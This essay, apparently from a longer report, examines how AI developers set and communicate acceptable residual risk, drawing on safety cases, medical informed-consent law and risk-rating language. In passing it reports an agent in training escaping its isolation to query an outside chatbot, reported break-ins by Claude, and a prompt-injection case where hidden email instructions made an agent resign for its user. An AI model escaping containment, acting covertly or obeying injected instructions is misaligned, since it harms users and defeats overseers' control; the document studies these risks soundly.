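Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. "Minimize" suggests that the company will make the risk as small as it can, but "sufficiently" allows it to stop once the risk is acceptable, and OpenAI does not state the acceptable level as a probability. ALARP is also imprecise, but it at least requires the owner to weigh each rejected safeguard against its cost.

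The Preparedness Framework is clearer about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the tests and safeguards, including an assessment of residual risk, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. No one in it represents the people who could die in an attack carried out with the model's help, although the company may ask outside experts for advice.

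Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model that reached "Critical", the highest threshold, in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra neared that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

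OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it had left the safeguards for that level unspecified. Even so, rewriting the rules just as they are about to apply looks like changing the standard after seeing the result. Out of caution, OpenAI also stopped part of the training of its latest model for two weeks in August and added monitoring whose computing overhead Constantin put at about 20 per cent. A company that sets the criteria, measures the model and judges the outcome can act responsibly, but outsiders have little way to tell whether it would have done so if the delay and overhead had been greater.

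### Safety cases and the person who owns the risk

Engineers record such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them.

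A safety case for the bill-paying agent might begin with the claim that thieves will take no more than 10,000 euros a year from the company's customers. It would then list the hazards, such as hidden instructions in an email, with an argument that the company has controlled each one. Evidence such as test results or the code that enforces the payment limit would support each argument. The case would also record the remaining risk, for example that a thief could still take 50 euros at a time. A named person, whom safety engineers call the risk owner, then decides whether to accept this risk or spend more on reducing it.

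Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. Most safety cases proposed for advanced AI try to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers argue from decisions made throughout the design, with tests as only part of the evidence, and they keep revising the case until the aircraft is retired. An AI developer working in this way would also have to explain what it left out of the training data and why it chose one training method over another.

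The wording of the main claim also matters. Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier template for supporting the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. But that claim is a guarantee, which no argument could justify. Their own example has a similar weakness, because its top-level goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. A claim that the risk of such an impact is below a stated level would better fit the definition of safety they recommend.

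OpenAI has moved towards safety cases gradually. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

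One incident in that report shows what a safety case could add to such a review. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI now has a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and monitoring that stops a job automatically when it detects internet access. A safety case would include the risks that remain after these improvements. The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so the model could still do harm before the monitoring detects a problem, or through a connection that the monitoring misses.

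A risk owner can also sign a safety case without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming more likely as companies hurry and AI systems write more of the documents. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but now it may show only that a model can write a coherent document.

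The researchers propose that the decision-maker personally state that he or she understands the decision well enough, and that others be able to challenge that statement. The decision-maker would have to explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, list what he or she does not understand, and say whether it matters. The researchers worked through the method for an invented robotics company and found it usable, but they have not yet tried its tests on real decision-makers. If a chief executive had to publish such a list, the public would at least learn which part of the risk the company had accepted without understanding it.

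### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the residual risk from the company's models into marginal risk and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

This distinction underlies the policy change that Mowshowitz criticised. Anthropic now argues that promising to keep risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, Anthropic reasons, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

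The argument is reasonable as advice to one company whose rivals will go ahead regardless. It works less well when every company uses it. Suppose ten developers each release a model, and each model independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9 per cent

If one developer withdrew, the chance would fall to 4.4 per cent. Each of the ten can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about half a percentage point to a risk that would exceed 4 per cent without it. The public still faces a chance of almost 1 in 20 every year, and nobody has accepted responsibility for that combined risk.

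The result is stranger when the models are interchangeable. Suppose the danger comes from terrorists who need an AI model's help to make a weapon, any of the ten models would do, and the chance of an attack is 5 per cent a year. If one developer withdrew its model, the terrorists would use another and the risk would still be 5 per cent, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. Yet if all ten withdrew, the risk from AI would disappear.

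Anthropic's absolute measure catches the problem in both examples, because it is based on what would happen if everyone behaved as Anthropic does. A developer that reports only its marginal risk hides this problem. Anthropic reports both, and GovAI sees this as a way for the company to signal that the risk from the whole industry has become unacceptable, though the signal does not stop any developer. Anthropic has also made some conditional commitments, which aim at following stricter safety recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a sensible response to a collective action problem, but it leaves the public unprotected for as long as one important developer refuses. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate.

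OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Suppose that one of ten developers releases a model with weak safeguards and the other nine adopt OpenAI's rule. Each of the nine could lower its safeguards to just above the weakest and argue that its own change made no meaningful difference. Together, they would leave safeguards across the industry almost as weak as those of its least careful member. To prevent this, someone would have to assess the combined effect of the nine changes, which no single company is responsible for doing.

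A company must also decide what to count as a benefit. In February 2026, after rating the risks it examined as low or very low, Anthropic concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Unlike many companies, Anthropic published its reasoning, but it was judging its own value to society.

### What the public would accept

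Researchers have tried for more than fifty years to find out how much risk people will accept from a technology. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred this from behaviour by comparing deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of various activities. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose the activity, as skiers do, than when others impose it on them, as with electricity generation. His method assumes that people know the risks they run and approve of the risks they live with.

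In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. Their 76 participants, from the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their families, judged most of 30 activities and technologies to be riskier than they should be. They were willing to accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, and they set stricter standards for risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar or hard to control. The sample was small and unusual, but the result suggests that a regulator cannot assume people approve of a risk just because they have put up with it.

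The HSE's limits reflect a similar distinction, since they allow workers ten times the risk they allow the public. A customer who switches on the bill-paying agent is more like Starr's skier, provided that the company has told the customer about the thefts. Someone who dies in a pandemic started with an AI model's help may never have used AI. People would probably demand a much lower risk of such a pandemic, and individual consent cannot determine whether that risk is acceptable, because everyone is exposed whether they agree or not.

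In 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues reported that people surveyed in China would tolerate self-driving cars only if the cars were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan studied why Americans also demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average, so they do not want to be driven by a machine that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

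Regulators therefore face a dilemma. If they wait for self-driving cars that are five times as safe, people will die in accidents that a car twice as safe would have prevented. If they don't wait, they impose a risk that many people say they reject. The dilemma is easier to state for cars than for advanced AI, because self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers and police records show how often those drivers kill people, while there is no similar record for AI catastrophes.

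Opinion polls that ask whether people worry about AI do not show how much risk they would accept. A very worried person may accept a small chance of disaster in return for new medicines, even if a calmer person would not. A useful survey would have to state a probability, a period, a harm and a benefit, and ask whether the exchange is acceptable. Even then, the answers might differ a great deal depending on whether the survey described the same risk as 1 in 1,000 a year or about 1 in 10 over a century.

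### Whether a numerical limit is honest

Since the HSE and the NRC can publish numbers for the risk they are willing to accept, it seems natural to ask AI regulators to do the same. The public would then know how much risk the regulator accepts and could compare AI with other dangers, and a company would find it harder to relax its standard unnoticed.

The objection to a numerical risk limit is that nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to apply it. Suppose one group of experts puts the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in a million. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a company could pass or fail depending on which estimate it used. Butler and Finelli found that testing could not show that flight software met the failure rates industry demanded. The risk of an AI-assisted attack is harder to estimate because it also depends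 on what attackers do. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for advanced AI.

Developers have mostly responded by setting limits on capabilities. Testers can at least investigate whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. But the public can't learn from a capability threshold how much risk the developer accepts once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's current policy calls instead for "a strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which developers would use explicit limits on risk to help choose their capability thresholds, but would not yet base decisions mainly on risk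 estimates.

A regulator can honestly set a limit on risk however poor the estimates are, because a limit such as "We will not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year" expresses what the regulator values. A company that says "This model's risk is 1 in 20,000 a year" is making a factual claim, and it is overclaiming if it lacks adequate evidence. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that a limit has been met, but not a reason to avoid setting one.

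A regulator that sets a limit must also say what happens when the estimates fall on both sides of it. If the developer has to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the disagreement between the two groups of experts keeps the model off the market, whereas if the regulator has to show that the risk is above 1 in 10,000, the model can be released despite the disagreement. With estimates this far apart, who has the burden of proof may matter more than whether the limit is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

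## Informed consent in medicine and its limits as a model

Surgeons can't promise that an operation will succeed, or even that it will do no harm. Under informed consent, the doctor explains the important risks and the alternatives, and the patient decides whether to go ahead. If the patient agrees, the surgeon can operate without guaranteeing anything. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether the remaining risk from their models is acceptable, which raises the question of whether they could seek the consent of the people who bear that risk.

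### Two surgeons who promised a result

George Hawkins had a scar on the palm of his right hand from an electrical burn. A doctor named McGee offered to cut it out and graft skin from Hawkins's chest in its place. In *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire considered two remarks that McGee had allegedly made before the operation. The court treated the remark that Hawkins would be in hospital for three or four days as a prediction, and held that McGee owed nothing for getting it wrong. But it held that a jury could treat the remark "I will guarantee to make the hand a hundred per cent perfect hand" as a binding promise.

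McGee argued that no reasonable person would take such words literally, because everyone knows that surgery is uncertain. The judges might have agreed if he had only been answering a worried family, but there was evidence that he had repeatedly asked Hawkins's father for the chance to operate. Hawkins's lawyer suggested that McGee wanted to experiment with skin grafts, in which he had little experience. A jury could infer that he meant the family to believe the guarantee and agree to the operation. The court ordered a new trial, at which the jury was to award the difference in value between a good hand and the one Hawkins now had. The two sides then settled for $1,400 and legal fees, according to a 1978 account in a Harvard law students' newspaper.

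In *Sullivan v. O'Connor* (1973), a surgeon had promised a professional entertainer that two operations would improve her nose. She needed three, and they left her nose flattened, bulbous and asymmetrical. The jury found that the surgeon had broken his promise but had not been negligent, and awarded her $13,500. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the award, and Justice Kaplan explained why courts are wary of such claims. Doctors "can seldom in good faith promise specific results", so most of them probably don't. A doctor may say something cheerful because it helps the patient, and a disappointed patient may later remember it as a promise. Courts allow these claims but insist on clear proof, because enforcing every such remark might lead doctors to practise defensively, and enforcing none would let charlatans promise anything.

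An AI company that advertises an agent to millions of people is closer to McGee than to a doctor offering comfort. Because the company wants customers to switch the agent on, customers have good reason to take "It is safe" at face value.

### What a doctor must disclose

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist, had an operation for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about 1 per cent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice because patients might refuse surgery they needed.

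In 1972, most American courts decided whether a doctor had told a patient enough by looking at what other doctors customarily disclosed. That year, in *Canterbury v. Spence*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that standard because it would let doctors determine how much patients have a right to know. The court held that doctors must disclose every material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding about treatment. Doctors need not list every remote danger, or dangers that most people know about, such as infection. But even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material.

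The court recognised two exceptions. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and may withhold information that would itself harm the patient. The second exception does not cover a doctor who stays silent only because the patient might refuse.

British courts took longer to reach the same position. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, gave birth to her first child in Scotland in 1999. In 9 to 10 per cent of births to diabetic women, the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis without medical help. Montgomery had said more than once she was worried about her baby's size, but her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk.

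McLellan was thinking of a smaller risk, that of a grave outcome, and considered it too small to discuss. When the shoulders get stuck, about 0.2 per cent of babies suffer nerve damage that can disable an arm, and fewer than 0.1 per cent suffer brain damage or death from lack of oxygen. Combined with the chance of the shoulders getting stuck, this put the risk for Montgomery's baby at about 1 in 5,000 for the first harm and less than 1 in 10,000 for the second. McLellan also thought that if she raised the risk, "most women will actually say, 'I'd rather have a caesarean section'". Montgomery's son got stuck for 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have prevented the injury.

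In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled in Montgomery's favour. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Australian judges had developed the second part of this test in the case of a woman, already blind in one eye, who had not been told that an operation might blind her in the other.

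The Supreme Court held that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", since it also depends on the kind of harm, the expected benefit and the alternatives. A risk of 1 in 10,000 may matter a great deal to a woman who can choose a caesarean and hardly at all to one who can't. The judges added that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature. By that standard, an AI company does not inform its customers just by publishing a long system card and making them tick a box.

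Spence and McLellan both feared that patients who knew the risk would make the wrong choice. But if knowing about a risk would change many patients' minds, the risk is clearly material to their decision. A company has the same bad reason for silence if it leaves a danger off its set-up screen because mentioning it would stop customers from switching the feature on.

### How much patients understand

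*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had joined medical trials and found that understanding had not improved in thirty years. About 76 per cent of participants knew that they could withdraw at any time, but only 55 per cent could name at least one risk. About half understood that their treatment was assigned at random.

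Patients often don't notice how little they have understood. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes an Argentine study in which 51 per cent of participants rated their knowledge of a trial as high, but only 14 per cent reached that level on a test. Doctors may not notice either. In *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice* (2025), Bär, Bock and colleagues asked patients in Leipzig, straight after they had talked to an anaesthetist, to name the type of anaesthesia, one risk and any alternatives they had discussed. Of the 366 patients whom the researchers could classify, 197 got at least one answer wrong. The anaesthetists believed that 94 per cent of those 197 had understood, and 95 per cent of the others, so their impression of a patient was almost useless as a check.

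Better materials, such as decision aids, do help. These aids set out the options with evidence on their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and made patients 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. Patients were probably also 1.75 times as likely to choose an option that matched their informed values. Aids used during a consultation lengthened it by only a minute and a half. However, many patients can still be misinformed if few judge the risks correctly under usual care. For example, if 30 in 100 did so without an aid, about 58 would with one, leaving about 42 who were still wrong.

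Specific information seems to work better than a general form. In a British project in the review *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, patients about to have a knee replacement showed 82 per cent understanding with a form written for that operation, against 58 per cent with the standard form. *Improved Perioperative Risk Education* (Ehrentraut, Puskarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested an interactive online course on the risks of anaesthesia. Patients who had taken the course typically recognised 13 of 15 real risks in a list that also contained five false ones, while patients who had watched an unrelated video recognised 11. Both results look better than those of Tam and colleagues, partly because recognising a risk on a list is easier than naming one from memory.

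Presenting the same material on video may not improve comprehension. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* reports a randomised trial with 884 participants in the comprehension analysis. Of those who received only text, 87 per cent answered at least five of seven questions correctly, and none of the three kinds of video tested raised that figure.

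People who remember facts may also be unable to apply them. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* compared the two forms of consent using eleven factual questions and one that required an inference. Participants got about 90 per cent of the factual answers right, but only about 35 per cent answered the inference question correctly, whichever form they had used. One question is weak evidence, but it is easy to imagine the same problem with AI agents. A customer could correctly repeat that "documents may contain malicious instructions" without realising that a stranger who knows their email address could try to empty their bank account.

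### A user, a worker and a bystander

Consent can justify exposing a patient to risk because the doctor asks first and the patient can refuse, has an alternative, and understands enough to choose. With AI, the extent to which these conditions hold varies greatly depending on who is at risk.

A user who switches on an AI agent is in the position closest to a patient's. Microsoft's experimental Windows agent, Copilot Actions, can organise files and send emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks*, the agent is off by default, and Microsoft tells users to understand the security implications before they turn it on. Users can refuse and keep sorting their own files. But the warning that Tom's Hardware quotes lists harms such as data theft and malware without their likelihood. McLellan could have given Montgomery a figure based on thousands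 of earlier births, whereas a company with a new agent usually has only an attack success rate from its own tests.

The company that sells the bill-paying agent has one advantage over a doctor. Its agent has access to the customer's account, so the set-up screen could state the most that a thief could take from that customer. The company could also check understanding with a question that requires an inference, such as "If a stranger emails you an invoice, could the agent pay it?" A customer who answers "no" is not ready to consent. Even with an excellent set-up screen, the company would not have consent from other people whose information is in the customer's inbox, such as a plumber who sent bank details or a friend who shared medical news.

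A worker has much less control. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes agents that send email, update calendars and connect to an organisation's business systems, and the employer decides whether to adopt them. It's FOSS's *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware* notes that only someone with administrator access can set up Copilot Actions. On office computers, that is usually the IT department, so the person who reads the warning may not be the one whose files the agent opens.

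The worker can object, but objecting may damage their career, and the next employer may use the same software. For similar reasons, European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to how their employer handles their personal data. Workers need protections that do not depend on individual consent. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. The council can refuse without putting an individual worker's job at risk. The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system at work, but an agent that answers email would not normally count as high-risk.

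A bystander to a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help, meets none of the conditions for informed consent. The bystander may never have heard of the model. No developer asked for their consent, and they had no way to refuse the risk and nowhere safer to go.

Medicine's emergency exception to informed consent doesn't fit AI developers, though they might compare themselves to a doctor who has no time to ask. The exception applies when a patient can't consent and delay would do more harm than treatment. Even then, the D.C. Circuit said, the doctor should try to reach a relative. The public is able to answer, and developers spend months preparing a model, so they have time to ask somebody.

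### Whether warnings shift responsibility to users

Critics suspect that companies warn users in order to blame them later. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams. Training people helps against scams, which exploit trust and inattention, but users can't repair the weakness in the model that prompt injection exploits. The Decoder argues that the comparison therefore shifts responsibility onto users. OODA Loop's *Critics scoff after Microsoft warns AI feature can infect machines* reports that, after Microsoft's warning about Copilot Actions, critics asked why technology companies release features before they understand and contain the dangers.

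Users do control part of their exposure, because they choose which accounts the agent can reach. OpenAI advises them to keep it logged out where possible and to give it explicit instructions. A customer who keeps 200 euros in the only account the agent can use will lose at most 200 euros, whatever the model does. The underlying weakness is the developer's, but that doesn't justify hiding from customers how they can limit their losses.

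Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether a careful user could have prevented the harm. In an attack OpenAI discovered in its own tests, an email contained hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user then asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, and the agent resigned on the user's behalf. The user's request was explicit and ordinary, so the advice about instructions would not have helped. OpenAI says its updated agent detects this attack and asks the user what to do.

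In medical law, a patient who consents to a risk does not thereby consent to carelessness. Canterbury sued over the missing warning, but he also claimed that Spence had operated badly and that the hospital had left him unattended in a bed without a side rail. The D.C. Circuit held that a jury should consider those claims too. Even if Spence had disclosed the 1 per cent risk and Canterbury had accepted it, the hospital could still have been liable for the missing rail.

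A payment limit on the bill-paying agent protects customers as a bed rail would have protected Canterbury. The critics are right that the company has shifted its own responsibility onto customers if it could easily have included a limit and instead told them to be careful. But if it has set a low limit and tells customers what they risk by raising it, the warning gives them a real choice. The EU's AI Act likewise puts design and controls before information for high-risk systems.

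### Who can accept a risk for everyone

Giving every bystander a veto over AI would not help, because one refusal among eight billion people would stop every model, including one that might find a medicine someone else needs. Philosophers recognize the same problem in ordinary life, where anyone who drives a car endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. If imposing any risk without consent were wrong, most everyday activities would be wrong.

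Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights, and considered allowing some risky activities provided that victims receive compensation. Compensation works tolerably well for car accidents, but it fails for a catastrophe that kills the people who should receive it or costs more than any company or insurer can pay.

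Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different condition in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can give way if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from traffic and in return get ambulances and stocked shops. A farmer who shares the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic but gets no benefit from AI could reasonably complain, even if the world as a whole gains. To satisfy Hansson's condition, a developer would have to show who benefits, not just that the total benefit is large.

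Some philosophers would instead ask whether the policy improves each person's prospects in advance, an approach Johann Frick defended in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Suppose AI medicines reduce everyone's annual chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, while AI-assisted attacks increase it by 1 in 100,000. Everyone's prospects improve, so everyone seems to have a reason to agree.

But people who know only their own risk can't tell whether they would die separately or together. In a country of 10 million people, an annual risk of death of 1 in 100,000 could mean that attacks kill about 100 people every year, or that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills everyone. Each citizen's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases. Yet most people would probably think it much worse to lose the whole country, with its future generations and everything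 its people had built. Even if every citizen judged their own risk correctly and accepted it, they might have overlooked what they could lose together, which is a reason for them to decide as a community.

A developer cannot accept a risk on other people's behalf by arguing that reasonable people would accept it. In medicine, the reasonable-person standard determines what a doctor must disclose, but the actual patient decides whether to have the operation. Anthropic helped with disclosure by publishing its societal cost-benefit reasoning, but it did not obtain anyone's agreement.

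Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide for the public, because they can prohibit an activity and voters can remove them. However, a pandemic can spread to countries where they have no authority. Children and future generations have no vote, and few legislators have time to study test results.

Regulators can examine each new model and reconsider a decision when the evidence changes. But they are unelected and depend on developers for much of their information, so they need rules from a legislature and supervision by courts. Medicine has a similar arrangement for choices that individual patients can't make. The UK Supreme Court noted in Montgomery that the treatment on offer also depends on administrators' decisions about money and resources, which people can challenge under public law.

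Citizens' assemblies come closest to the understanding that consent requires. Organisers choose ordinary people at random, and these people hear from experts and discuss a question over several days or months. Ireland convened 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other questions. They recommended change, and voters removed the ban in a referendum in 2018. The members could not consent for the rest of the country, but they could show what people concluded once they had time to learn about the subject.

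Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a similar method in 1976, when many residents feared that Harvard's planned experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, might release a new disease. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local residents. After hearing scientists on both sides, the board recommended allowing the work under stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council made those safeguards law in 1977. People in neighbouring towns had no say, although an escaped germ could have reached them too.

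For AI, an assembly could advise on how much risk people would accept, a legislature could set the limit, and a regulator could apply it to each model. That would be much better than leaving the decision to developers, but it would not be consent. An official describing the result honestly would say that Parliament had accepted the risk on the public's behalf, not that the public had consented.

Patients can also change their minds until the anaesthetic takes effect. A legislature can keep a similar option if a model runs only on the developer's computers, by approving it for a year at a time and ordering the developer to switch it off if the evidence gets worse. It loses this option once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Thousands of people may have downloaded them, so the public cannot reverse a decision to allow publication.

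## Stating the size of a risk in words and numbers

A legislature that approves a model for a year at a time needs to know how large the risk is, and so does a customer deciding whether an agent may send payments. Both depend largely on short statements from the developer, such as "very low risk" or "1 in 1,000".

### Likelihood, severity and evidence

A statement about risk can report how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how good the evidence is. The company selling the bill-paying agent might tell its customers: "We expect thieves to succeed about 200 times this year among our 100,000 customers. No theft will exceed 50 euros. The first figure comes from last year's complaints and the second from a limit in the payment program." If the figure of 200 were a guess, a cautious customer might wait a year before switching the agent on, even though the stated likelihood and maximum loss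 would be the same.

People easily confuse how likely an event is with how much evidence supports the estimate. A coin that has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses has about a 50 per cent chance of landing heads next time. Someone holding a bent coin that nobody has tossed might also say 50 per cent. Thirty tosses could greatly change the estimate for the bent coin but would hardly affect the estimate for the first coin.

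Some organisations have rules to keep likelihood and confidence separate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence, which depends on the evidence and on how much experts agree. A 2015 directive for American intelligence agencies forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

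Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discussed likelihood and severity separately. One of the threats was sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic was concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50 per cent or more relative to its starting level, but did not give that level. A 50 per cent increase would add 1 in 200 to a starting chance of 1 in 100, but only 1 in 2 million to a starting chance of 1 in a million.

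Proportional increases have misled the public before. In 1995 British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had gone from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in 1996.

### From "very low" to "low"

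Anthropic has used "very low" to describe different levels of risk that its own models will cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models in use that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from the more capable Mythos Preview as "very low" too, but higher than the risk from its predecessors.

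The April rating indicated that the risk had risen, but not whether by a tenth or tenfold. If "very low" covers everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow a hundredfold and still be rated "very low".

In June, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected this slip in the summary 16 days after the card's publication date. Until then, anyone who read only the summary saw "low", the rating that Anthropic would announce as an increase in August.

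That increase came on 14 August, when Anthropic published its next risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here roughly means a model acting in ways its developers would find unethical or clearly objectionable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The February and August ratings are not strictly comparable, because the August one covers stronger models, including an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2.

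Can one word carry both likelihood and doubt? Mathematically, it can. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument puts a risk extremely low, the chance that the argument is wrong may contribute more to the risk than the figure it arrives at. Suppose that Anthropic's argument, if sound, shows a risk of 1 in 10,000, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument is flawed. (These figures are invented.) If the company is 99 per cent sure of its argument, the overall risk is:

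0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90 per cent, the overall risk becomes:

0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 900

The overall risk has risen more than fivefold, although the argument is unchanged, so Anthropic had a good reason to raise its rating. The incidents were evidence about how far the company could trust its own reasoning, so The Next Web was only partly right to describe the change in rating as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

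Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* examines that reasoning claim by claim. Much of it depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them act against their developers' wishes without leaving signs for monitors to find. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, so its confidence in the rating shouldn't be much higher than its confidence in this claim. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice dangerous behaviour, because it overlooked Claude's break-ins at real companies until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

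A regulator can't tell from the rating "low" what to do about the risk. If Anthropic knew that the risk was 1 in 900, more research into its size would be pointless, and the regulator should ask for better safeguards. If most of the 1 in 900 comes from doubt about an argument, the regulator might first ask someone to test that argument. Anthropic explained the doubt in the body of its report, but a reader who saw only the rating would have missed it.

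An insurer could not set a premium from the rating either, and a legislature could not compare it with the limits that Britain's Health and Safety Executive publishes. Anthropic says its risk reports "quantify risk", but the ratings in the February table are all in words. Readers can learn from the August change that the company thought its position had worsened, but not what rating would make it stop. Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly.

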